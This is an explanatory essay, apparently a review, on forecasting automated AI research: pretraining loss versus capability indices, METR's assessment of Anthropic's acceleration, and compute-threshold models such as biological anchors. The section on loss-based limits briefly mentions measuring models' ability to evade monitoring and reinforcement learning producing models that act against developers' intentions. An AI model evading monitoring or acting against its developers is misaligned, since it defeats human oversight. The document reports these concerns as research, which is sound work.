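| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Epoch AI's capability index, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but their pretraining losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it comes from the computation o3 does before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

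Pretraining loss fails as a general measure of ability when developers are improving their models by means other than pretraining. An estimate of effective compute made from loss at the end of 2025 would have shown almost no progress by OpenAI since GPT-4, even though reasoning models had greatly improved results in mathematics and programming over that period.

Lower loss still has value. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model, so this comparison is closer to a test of pretraining alone. Forecasters need to know how much each source contributes to overall progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measures this for models that anyone can download.

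Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in tokenizers. A formula using only loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress would have happened without any reduction in loss, with a range of 35% to 75%.

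The result also weakens Ord's objection about code. Ivanov calculated losses separately on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, and got similar estimates from each. This is good evidence that a test on code can represent pretraining quality more broadly, although only for open models.

The split probably doesn't apply to every period. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the sample excludes the change from GPT-4o to o1, when almost all the gain came without lower loss. Release date is also a proxy for every improvement other than loss over those 18 months, including better training tasks and distillation from stronger models. Effective compute calculated from loss omits all these gains, and their size varies from year to year.

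### Why the indices didn't bend in 2026

Pretraining loss has fallen steeply since February 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a break at that time. If lower loss improves ability, the fall should have shown up in the indices.

The missing gain could be large. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, the fall in loss from about 0.90 to below 0.80 in 2026 would have added more than 35 points within a year, on top of any gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's trend for the best models is less than half that, at 16.6 points a year.

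One possible explanation, which Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested in a METR research note on 5 December, is that models also differ in how much they gain from using many output tokens to work through a problem. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Both indices reflect the skill because they let models use output tokens flexibly, but log-perplexity doesn't measure it. As Pachocki notes, step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Techkoll says METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

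On this account, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output tokens, and its progress in 2026 came more from pretraining. If pretraining added 2 index points and better use of tokens added 14 in one year, and each added 8 the next, the index would rise by 16 points in both years, even though pretraining's share of the gain had grown from an eighth to half.

The explanation fits the record of OpenAI's models, but it requires one contribution to shrink by about as much as the other grows. That could happen if a company moves researchers and computing power from one kind of work to the other. This shift isn't enough by itself if lower loss still raises the index as much as it did for GPT-4.5, because pretraining alone would then have pushed the index well above its trend. Lower loss may add fewer points once a model can reason at length, because both help with many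 of the same questions. The index may also understate differences among the strongest models if too few of its benchmarks are still hard for them.

Extending the trend in OpenAI's loss since February implies a sharp acceleration, while extending the ECI trend implies that progress has continued at the pace set by reasoning models. Forecasters can't resolve this disagreement by choosing the more convenient measure. It could help if developers published each pretrained model's loss and its scores at several fixed budgets of output tokens, because researchers could then estimate what pretraining adds at each budget.

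### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki wanted, in part, to help companies slow down together. He proposed that they agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

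The first limitation of pretraining loss is that it does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also thinks companies could evade a limit at almost no cost by changing how they train or test a model to raise its measured loss without making it less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. This is mainly a problem for regulators, since companies have little reason to inflate their losses while no limit depends on them. If a limit came into force, forecasters could no longer rely on reported losses either.

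His remaining objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies could use the delay from a limit to find better ways to train.

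Based on Ivanov's estimate, a limit that held loss constant would cut the pace of progress by about half at most, if the results for open models carried over to the leading companies. The real reduction could be smaller, because companies would shift effort to whatever the limit didn't cover.

### What the measures reveal about research ability

A model's loss on OpenAI's code seems to be only a partial test of research ability, because researchers have usually chosen the experiment before writing the first line, and most of the tokens that follow are routine. Still, much of a research company's code exists to run experiments, so a model that predicts it well must understand a good deal about how people build and train AI systems.

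Pretraining loss is an average over all tokens, so it barely reflects research judgement. If one token in every thousand reflects a real research decision, a model that doubled the probability it gave to those tokens would lower its average loss by only 0.0007, about a third of the 0.002 that separates GPT-4o from o3. A large improvement in research taste could therefore barely change the loss, while better prediction of ordinary code could account for all of a large drop.

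Forecasters also can't infer a model's abilities from its loss alone. Pachocki could say that groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76 because OpenAI had already seen it happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster who sets a threshold for automated research at a log-perplexity of, say, 0.65 has no observation to base it on.

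Capability indices come closer than pretraining loss to measuring research ability because they score finished work, but they reflect only the abilities their benchmarks test. Epoch AI points out that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, tests models on unusual machine learning problems, so it arguably resembles a small piece of AI research more closely than a mathematics contest does. But it supplies the problem and a way to score the answer, both of which researchers often have to work out themselves.

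The index also summarises each model in a single number, which works well when abilities rise together but is misleading about a skill that lags behind. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to choose experiments, for example. In their latest round of tests, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

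Kaplan would therefore supplement loss with measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure is the closest to what forecasters want to know, but outsiders can seldom check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the remaining evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the assessment's graph of AECI scores using different selections of models, and finds that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a moderately faster trend, also matches the data quite well.

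## Research labour and experiment compute

Compute enters forecasts of automated research in two places because developers use it both to train models and to test ideas. More training compute usually makes a model more capable, while the supply of chips limits how many experiments a developer's researchers, human or artificial, can finish. Epoch AI describes the final training run as the last step of a long exploration, in which companies pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models they never release.

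A developer with a capable model but few chips may therefore produce little research. Suppose it has 100,000 chips for experiments and a typical test occupies 1,000 of them for a day, so it can run 100 tests a day. If its AI systems propose and code 1,000 tests a day, 900 have to wait. The developer gains only if the AI chooses better tests to run or finds a way to run them with less compute. The AI systems also need chips, which leaves fewer for the tests.

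A forecaster who uses a single growth rate for "compute" can miss part of the effect of a chip shortage. Slower growth in chips reduces effective compute directly by making training runs smaller. It also means fewer experiments, so algorithmic efficiency improves more slowly. The size of this slowdown depends on whether extra labour can make up for the missing experiments.

### Labour and compute in one formula

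Economists call a formula that turns inputs into output a production function. The simplest one in this debate is the Cobb-Douglas function,

speed of software progress = A × L^0.55 × K^0.45,

where L is research labour, K is experiment compute and A is a constant. Software here means every source of progress except additional chips. Tadepalli takes the exponents from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. With four times the labour and the same compute, progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Four times the compute with the same labour gives about 1.9 times the speed, and four times as much of both gives four times the speed.

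Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "four times the labour" strictly. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present AI assistance and having technical staff who worked without AI but did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. That is worth much more than hiring four times as many people because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ten people seldom get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

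The Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling. With enough labour, progress can be as fast as one likes on a fixed number of chips, which is hard to believe if most of the labour is waiting for results. A more general function limits how far labour can replace compute:

speed = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) and measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, the supply of compute limits how fast progress can go, however much labour is added. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. The table shows the speed of progress for illustrative values of σ when compute stays fixed and labour grows.

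| Labour | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | No maximum | 24 | 2.2 |

With four times the labour, the first two columns are too close to tell apart with real data, but with a hundred times the labour they differ by a factor of nearly two. Evidence from the early stages of automation is therefore a poor guide to what happens when AI does nearly all the work.

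### Automating part of the work

Forecasters often estimate the gain in labour from the share of tasks that AI can do. If tasks that used to fill a fraction f of researchers' time now take no time at all, researchers can finish the same mixture of work in the remaining 1 − f, so they work

1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast. Automating half the work doubles their speed, automating 90% makes them ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes them a hundred times as fast. Small errors matter a great deal near the end, because the difference between 95% and 98% is the difference between 20-fold and 50-fold. These are gains in labour only. With Greenblatt's exponents and fixed compute, automating 90% of the work would speed up software progress 3.5-fold.

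The formula overestimates the gain when automated tasks still take some time, for instance because people have to check the results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast and coding used to fill 60% of the week, the gain is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 8), or 2.1-fold, instead of the 2.5-fold the formula gives. The formula can also underestimate the gain, since researchers do more of the tasks that have become faster.

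Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded from this that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. A simple version of the calculation treats output as a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else. If code has an exponent of one-third and other work is unchanged, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. The result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. If AI takes two lines to do what people did in one, the gain falls to 1.6-fold. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

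In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task, and it compared the two models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well because the score is just the script's running time.

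Asking staff is easier but less reliable. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February, it gave little weight to the company's survey of model use because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own earlier research had found that people are bad at answering such questions. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models.

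### Whether experiments would hold back automated research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the question in terms of returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They consider the objection that finding better algorithms may require fast-growing computing power.

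Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips run twice as much AI labour. If labour were the only input, progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1. With Greenblatt's exponents and a fixed number of experiments, each doubling of labour raises research effort only 1.46-fold, so r has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. If better software also halves the compute each experiment needs, the number of experiments doubles along with the labour, and r again only has to exceed 1. With a σ of 0.5 and a fixed number of experiments, progress cannot keep accelerating at any value of r, because research effort can never rise more than 2.2-fold.

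In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw research compute, σ was about 2.6, which means that labour could easily replace compute. When they adjusted for the growing size of the leading models, in effect counting experiments at close to full scale, σ was near zero. The estimates differ because a developer whose research compute grows tenfold while its largest model grows twentyfold can run more small experiments but only half as many full-scale ones.

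Neither estimate should change a forecast much. Whitfill and Wu had data from only four companies, over a period when staff and compute both grew quickly, so they had little chance to observe what happens when one grows and the other doesn't. Their results do help identify the disagreement, which is about how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn something useful from it.

In a separate essay, Davidson replies to the bottleneck objection partly by arguing that many useful experiments are small and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for all of them. More able researchers would also learn more from each experiment, and choosing experiments well is a large part of research taste. They can also switch from a line of research that needs too much compute to one that needs less. Davidson also distrusts elasticities estimated from modest changes in labour or compute,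 since automated research could involve changes of a thousandfold or more.

The evidence on algorithms supports part of this. Experiments that use little compute would have been enough to find many of the smaller improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but they would have understated the benefit of the two largest, which grows with scale.

Full-scale experiments may also be less scarce than the near-zero estimate implies. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, costs about $220 million. At that price, Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about 20 such runs, or 2,000 runs a hundredth of the size. Its largest models may cost far more to train, so the same budget would pay for fewer full-scale tests of them.

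Whitfill returned to the subject in 2026 with Tom Cunningham in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR's *Notes* describes as a model of how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could sustain itself. In the paper's extreme case, better algorithms are useless without enough training compute to exploit them. The dispute over σ leaves out this constraint, which could hold back automated researchers even if they could run as many experiments as they needed.

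### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about a real developer comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay for the work but supplied free tokens.

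METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's own capability index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

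The ratio depends a good deal on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 with models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Including unreleased models raised the ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR added Anthropic's recent internal models. From public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest line of models.

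METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the percentage applies to the logarithm of the speed-up, other factors alone would have made progress about 1.14 times as fast. METR thought non-AI factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

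The 80% is much harder to assess than the 1.9 because METR could publish little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying they could help other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the published interviews, dprkay counted two of eleven researchers who mentioned hiring as a factor, including one who called it the largest. Another researcher favoured an explanation based on a non-AI factor that Anthropic had redacted.

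The finding still surprised informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, used it to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration in effective compute must come from better methods. To double the overall pace, methods must improve three times as fast if they and training compute previously contributed equally on a logarithmic scale, or 2.5 times as fast if methods contributed twice as much. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

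Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, and so gives each an exponent of one-half. A two- to threefold gain in methods then requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up faster. Cotra therefore thinks that the gain in labour today may have to be around tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

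That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement is weaker support than it appears, because surveys of this kind are unreliable and Cotra's figure depends on an assumption about experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, getting better methods 2.8 times as fast takes about 6.5 times the labour if experiment compute grows no faster than before. If experiment compute increases along with labour, 2.8 times as much of each is enough.

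### Growth in research compute

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have increased its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. More productive researchers have more good ideas to test, so each additional chip becomes more valuable. A company that can buy chips at a constant price should then increase experiment compute by the same factor as labour. If both rise u-fold, progress speeds up by a factor of u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

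Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that Tadepalli splits the 80% METR had attributed to AI into 44% for AI's direct help and 36% for research compute, with the other 20% unexplained. For a 1.9-fold acceleration, the three corresponding factors would be about 1.33, 1.26 and 1.14.

METR's statement about training compute doesn't contradict this, because research compute can grow faster while compute for final training runs stays on its old trend. METR also reported no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli interprets that as a sign that Anthropic can obtain more compute. The interviews are also consistent with this, since one employee described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

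The constant price is the weak assumption. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or divert them from training and paying customers, and each further chip may cost more than the last. If the marginal cost rises 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute, the company's best response to a tenfold gain in labour is to only about double its compute. Labour then accounts for roughly 80% of their joint effect instead of 55%. Tadepalli considers such a steep rise unlikely. If labour and compute replace each other less easily than in Cobb-Douglas, labour's share stays below 75% even when the marginal cost quadruples with every doubling.

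Market conditions in 2026 make a moderate rise in price more plausible than a steep one. By Epoch AI's estimate, the leading developers still used only a minority of the world's AI compute, so a company with money could take over capacity from others, as Anthropic did from xAI. Anthropic could afford to do so. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.2 times its quarterly average for the first half, compared with the roughly 1.7 times that fourfold annual growth would have produced. However, customers may have used much of the added compute, and Tadepalli argues from what a sensible company would do rather than from records of what Anthropic did.

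The dispute is partly about how much credit AI should get for faster progress. Suppose AI doubles research labour, Anthropic responds by doubling research compute, and the rate of progress doubles. If Anthropic wouldn't have bought the chips without AI, one can fairly credit AI with the whole gain, and Tadepalli suggests that METR may have reasoned this way. But if the chips had been unavailable, progress would have been only 1.46 times as fast. A forecaster who expects chips to become scarce needs the lower figure.

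The attribution also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. By Cotra's summary, the company meets one of the policy's thresholds if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if this is plausibly because of automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Tadepalli's split would make that less clear, unless the company counts compute it bought because of AI as part of AI's contribution. On a related question, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

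### Late reinforcement learning

AI assistance isn't needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration if, as nostalgebraist suggests, large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough yet. If the industry had sped up once through reinforcement learning and again through AI assistance, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's rate of improvement doubled once. Anthropic now leads because its models were already improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up.

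METR's lower ratio for all developers fits this account, since that ratio includes OpenAI's models, which had already accelerated during METR's baseline period. So does METR's view that non-AI factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's explanation accounts for the start of the acceleration at least as well as AI assistance does.

The arrival of reinforcement learning is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's progress in 2026. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet models had already made large gains without lower pretraining loss before October 2025. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to those gains, so Anthropic probably adopted it gradually. More importantly, Anthropic's pretraining loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026. Reinforcement learning can't explain that, so something else must have improved too. It could have been AI assistance, more research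 compute or a larger model.

Several of these causes may have acted at once. In dprkay's version of METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, which a larger training run might explain, progress after the jump is 1.63 times as fast as before. Allowing researchers ten weeks to put an early version of Mythos to use raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently approached double the old rate.

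The explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If Anthropic merely adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late, its index scores should keep rising at roughly the present rate. If AI assistance is the main cause and experiments don't become a bottleneck, the scores should rise faster as the models improve. If research compute was a major cause, the pace should depend on how quickly Anthropic can keep adding chips. A year of scores from a handful of models is too little evidence to choose between these explanations, but Anthropic could narrow the choice considerably by publishing how much compute it spent on experiments in each quarter since 2024.

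## Thresholds drawn from the human brain and from task automation

More research labour and more experiment compute make effective compute grow faster, but a forecaster also has to decide how much effective compute automated research would require. In 2020, AI systems could do so little research that nobody could extrapolate from their test results to automated research. Forecasters therefore based their thresholds on the computation in human brains, the difficulty of telling a model's writing from a scientist's, and the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do.

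These models forecast broader milestones than the replacement of a developer's researchers. Some forecast transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and others forecast the automation of the whole economy. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so AI could take over that work before it could run a factory or a hospital.

### Biological anchors

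*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*.

The human brain is proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used the computation that produced it as a guide to how much a machine might need. That computation could mean one person's upbringing or the whole of evolution, and Cotra turned six interpretations into estimates. The weights below come from Epoch AI's guide to the report.

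| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learns from feedback covering 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback covering 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | (included above) |
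| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback covering 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | (included above) |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each has a wide distribution around it.

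The lifetime estimate assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 operations in total. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, had played for 10,000 lifetimes. A median of 10^27 implied a substantial chance that a company could have trained transformative AI with less compute than AlphaStar had used. Since nobody had done so, Cotra raised the median to 10^28.

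For the three neural network anchors, the formula is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at 10^16, ten times the estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size, with K and α estimated from earlier models. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has helped. H is very short for predicting the next word and could be years for running a company.

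### What Cotra measured and what she chose

Some inputs are well measured. The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, and biologists date the first nervous systems to around 600 million years ago. Estimates of the number of synapses and how often they fire are rougher but still come from observation.

The numbers that connect biology to machines are mostly judgements. Cotra described both the thousandfold adjustment to the lifetime anchor and the division of horizons into three categories as somewhat arbitrary, and the weights are also judgements. The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. In one of her examples, a fraction q of the training data teaches the quickest skills, the same fraction of what remains teaches the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take decades. Nobody knew whether q was closer to 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes,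 or to 0.2, which gives 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much training compute.

Cotra also tried to test the anchors. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so under one reading of the genome anchor, a mouse-sized model that could quickly master new video games should have cost only a few million dollars to train. Nobody had built one, and Cotra considered this substantial evidence against the anchor.

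David Schneider-Joseph later noticed a problem with Cotra's adjustment from brains to machines, and Alexander reported it in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later, yet Cotra used the result as the compute requirement for 2020 algorithms and projected algorithmic progress from that year. If compute requirements halve every two and a half years, starting the projection twenty years earlier changes the requirement 256-fold.

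### How the anchors led to 2050

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra projected how much compute a developer could afford. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. For each year, the model calculated the probability under each anchor that developers could afford the run, then took a weighted average of these probabilities.

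The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid overstating its precision. Cotra (2022) summarized the original forecast as a roughly 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same median. After 2025, the three trends combine to give growth of about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-3 used about 10^23 operations in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34. At 2.5-fold a year, closing that gap takes 29 years, until 2049. This calculation leaves out the early rise in spending and the later limits, but it shows that the forecast depended mainly on one central requirement and one growth rate.

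### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI avoided biology in its Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu set out in 2023. They imagined a judge who reads a text and must decide whether a model or a human expert wrote it. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains to tell, the model can presumably write papers as good as a scientist's.

The scaling law for pretraining connects this test to compute. In that law, E is the loss of a perfect predictor, so the difference between a model's loss L and E measures how far its predictions are from real text. An ideal judge gains on average L − E units of evidence from each token of human writing. The number of tokens a human judge needs is therefore about

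s × ln(odds) ÷ (L − E),

where "odds" is how sure the judge wants to be and s is the slowdown factor, the number of times more text a person needs than an ideal judge.

Epoch AI estimated the required length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. Its median slowdown factor was 53, so an ideal judge would need only about 400 tokens. For that judge to reach odds of ten to one, L − E must be about 0.006. With the scaling-law constants that Epoch AI used, a model reaches that value after about 10^34 operations. This training run is hypothetical, because it would need about 6,000 times as much text as Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate of the usable stock.

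The slowdown factor has a large effect because halving L − E takes about 90 times the compute. If people were ideal judges, the requirement would be around 10^45 instead of 10^34. Epoch AI took the factor from a poll of its own staff and called it perhaps the most subjective parameter. The factor's 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290, which give requirements of 5 × 10^38 and about 10^29 in this example.

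Epoch AI treats the requirement as a soft upper bound, since developers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. The argument is sound within its assumptions, but the bound is only as reliable as the slowdown factor. It also assumes that writing a convincing paper means being able to do the research. A model could describe an experiment convincingly without being able to choose it, carry it out or detect that it had failed.

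Epoch AI turned the upper bound of 10^34 into a central estimate of about 3 × 10^31 by multiplying its distance from 10^25 by five-sevenths on a logarithmic scale. This reduction of nearly 400-fold also rests on judgement. The model combined the estimate with projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and gave a median of 2029 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI warned that this result wasn't its authors' overall view.

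### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Cotra's model has a single threshold, but AI would probably automate some work long before the rest. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) modelled the transition from partial to full automation and its effect on AI progress. In the central scenario, AI needs 10^30 effective FLOP to do 1% of tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, 10^32 to do 20%, and 10^36 to do all of them.

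Automation speeds up the rest of the process by attracting investment and adding research labour. Davidson expected the transition from 20% to 100% to take about three years with this feedback. The 10,000-fold increase it requires would otherwise take about ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth.

Davidson chose the gap by combining seven considerations, including how AI's abilities change with model size in different fields and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. The evidence is indirect and can point to a small gap or a large one. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's, yet a chimpanzee can do almost none of the work people are paid for, which suggests that a small increase in compute could automate a great deal. But AI systems have needed many orders of magnitude more compute to master some tasks than others, which suggests a large gap, though neither comparison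 measures how many jobs a larger model could do.

The gap affects the date of the transition as well as its speed. A forecaster who knows that present models can do 1% of tasks can multiply those models' effective compute by the assumed millionfold gap to find the requirement for full automation. This method replaces the estimate of the brain's compute with an estimate of the share of tasks AI can do today, which is also hard to measure.

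Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) sets the training requirement in much the same way as Cotra did and also assumes a gap between 20% and 100% automation. It adds a fuller account of the economy, and Greenblatt, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, thought it showed better than earlier models how companies earn money from automation and invest it in more chip factories. Chip supply in the model therefore responds to AI's success, but this doesn't improve the evidence for the training requirement. With its median settings, GATE projects that AI that could do all the work will arrive in 2034.

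### The argument these models share

The four models differ in detail, but their forecasts depend on much the same premises:

1. Some amount of training compute would be enough for known methods to produce an AI that can do the work.
2. Brains, human writing or the tasks that AI can already do provide a rough estimate of that amount.
3. Better methods reduce the amount by a factor that forecasters can measure and project.
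4. Forecasters can project how much compute developers will be able to afford.
5. Once developers can afford the training run, the AI follows soon afterwards.

No one yet knows whether the methods of 2020 would have produced transformative AI with enough compute. Cotra allowed researchers a few years to design a suitable model, so she did not claim that simply enlarging GPT-3 would make it transformative. Reasoning models have since gained abilities through reinforcement learning that ordinary pretraining might never have produced. This helps the forecasts in practice, because developers can use the newer methods, but it makes a compute requirement stated in terms of the 2020 methods partly hypothetical.

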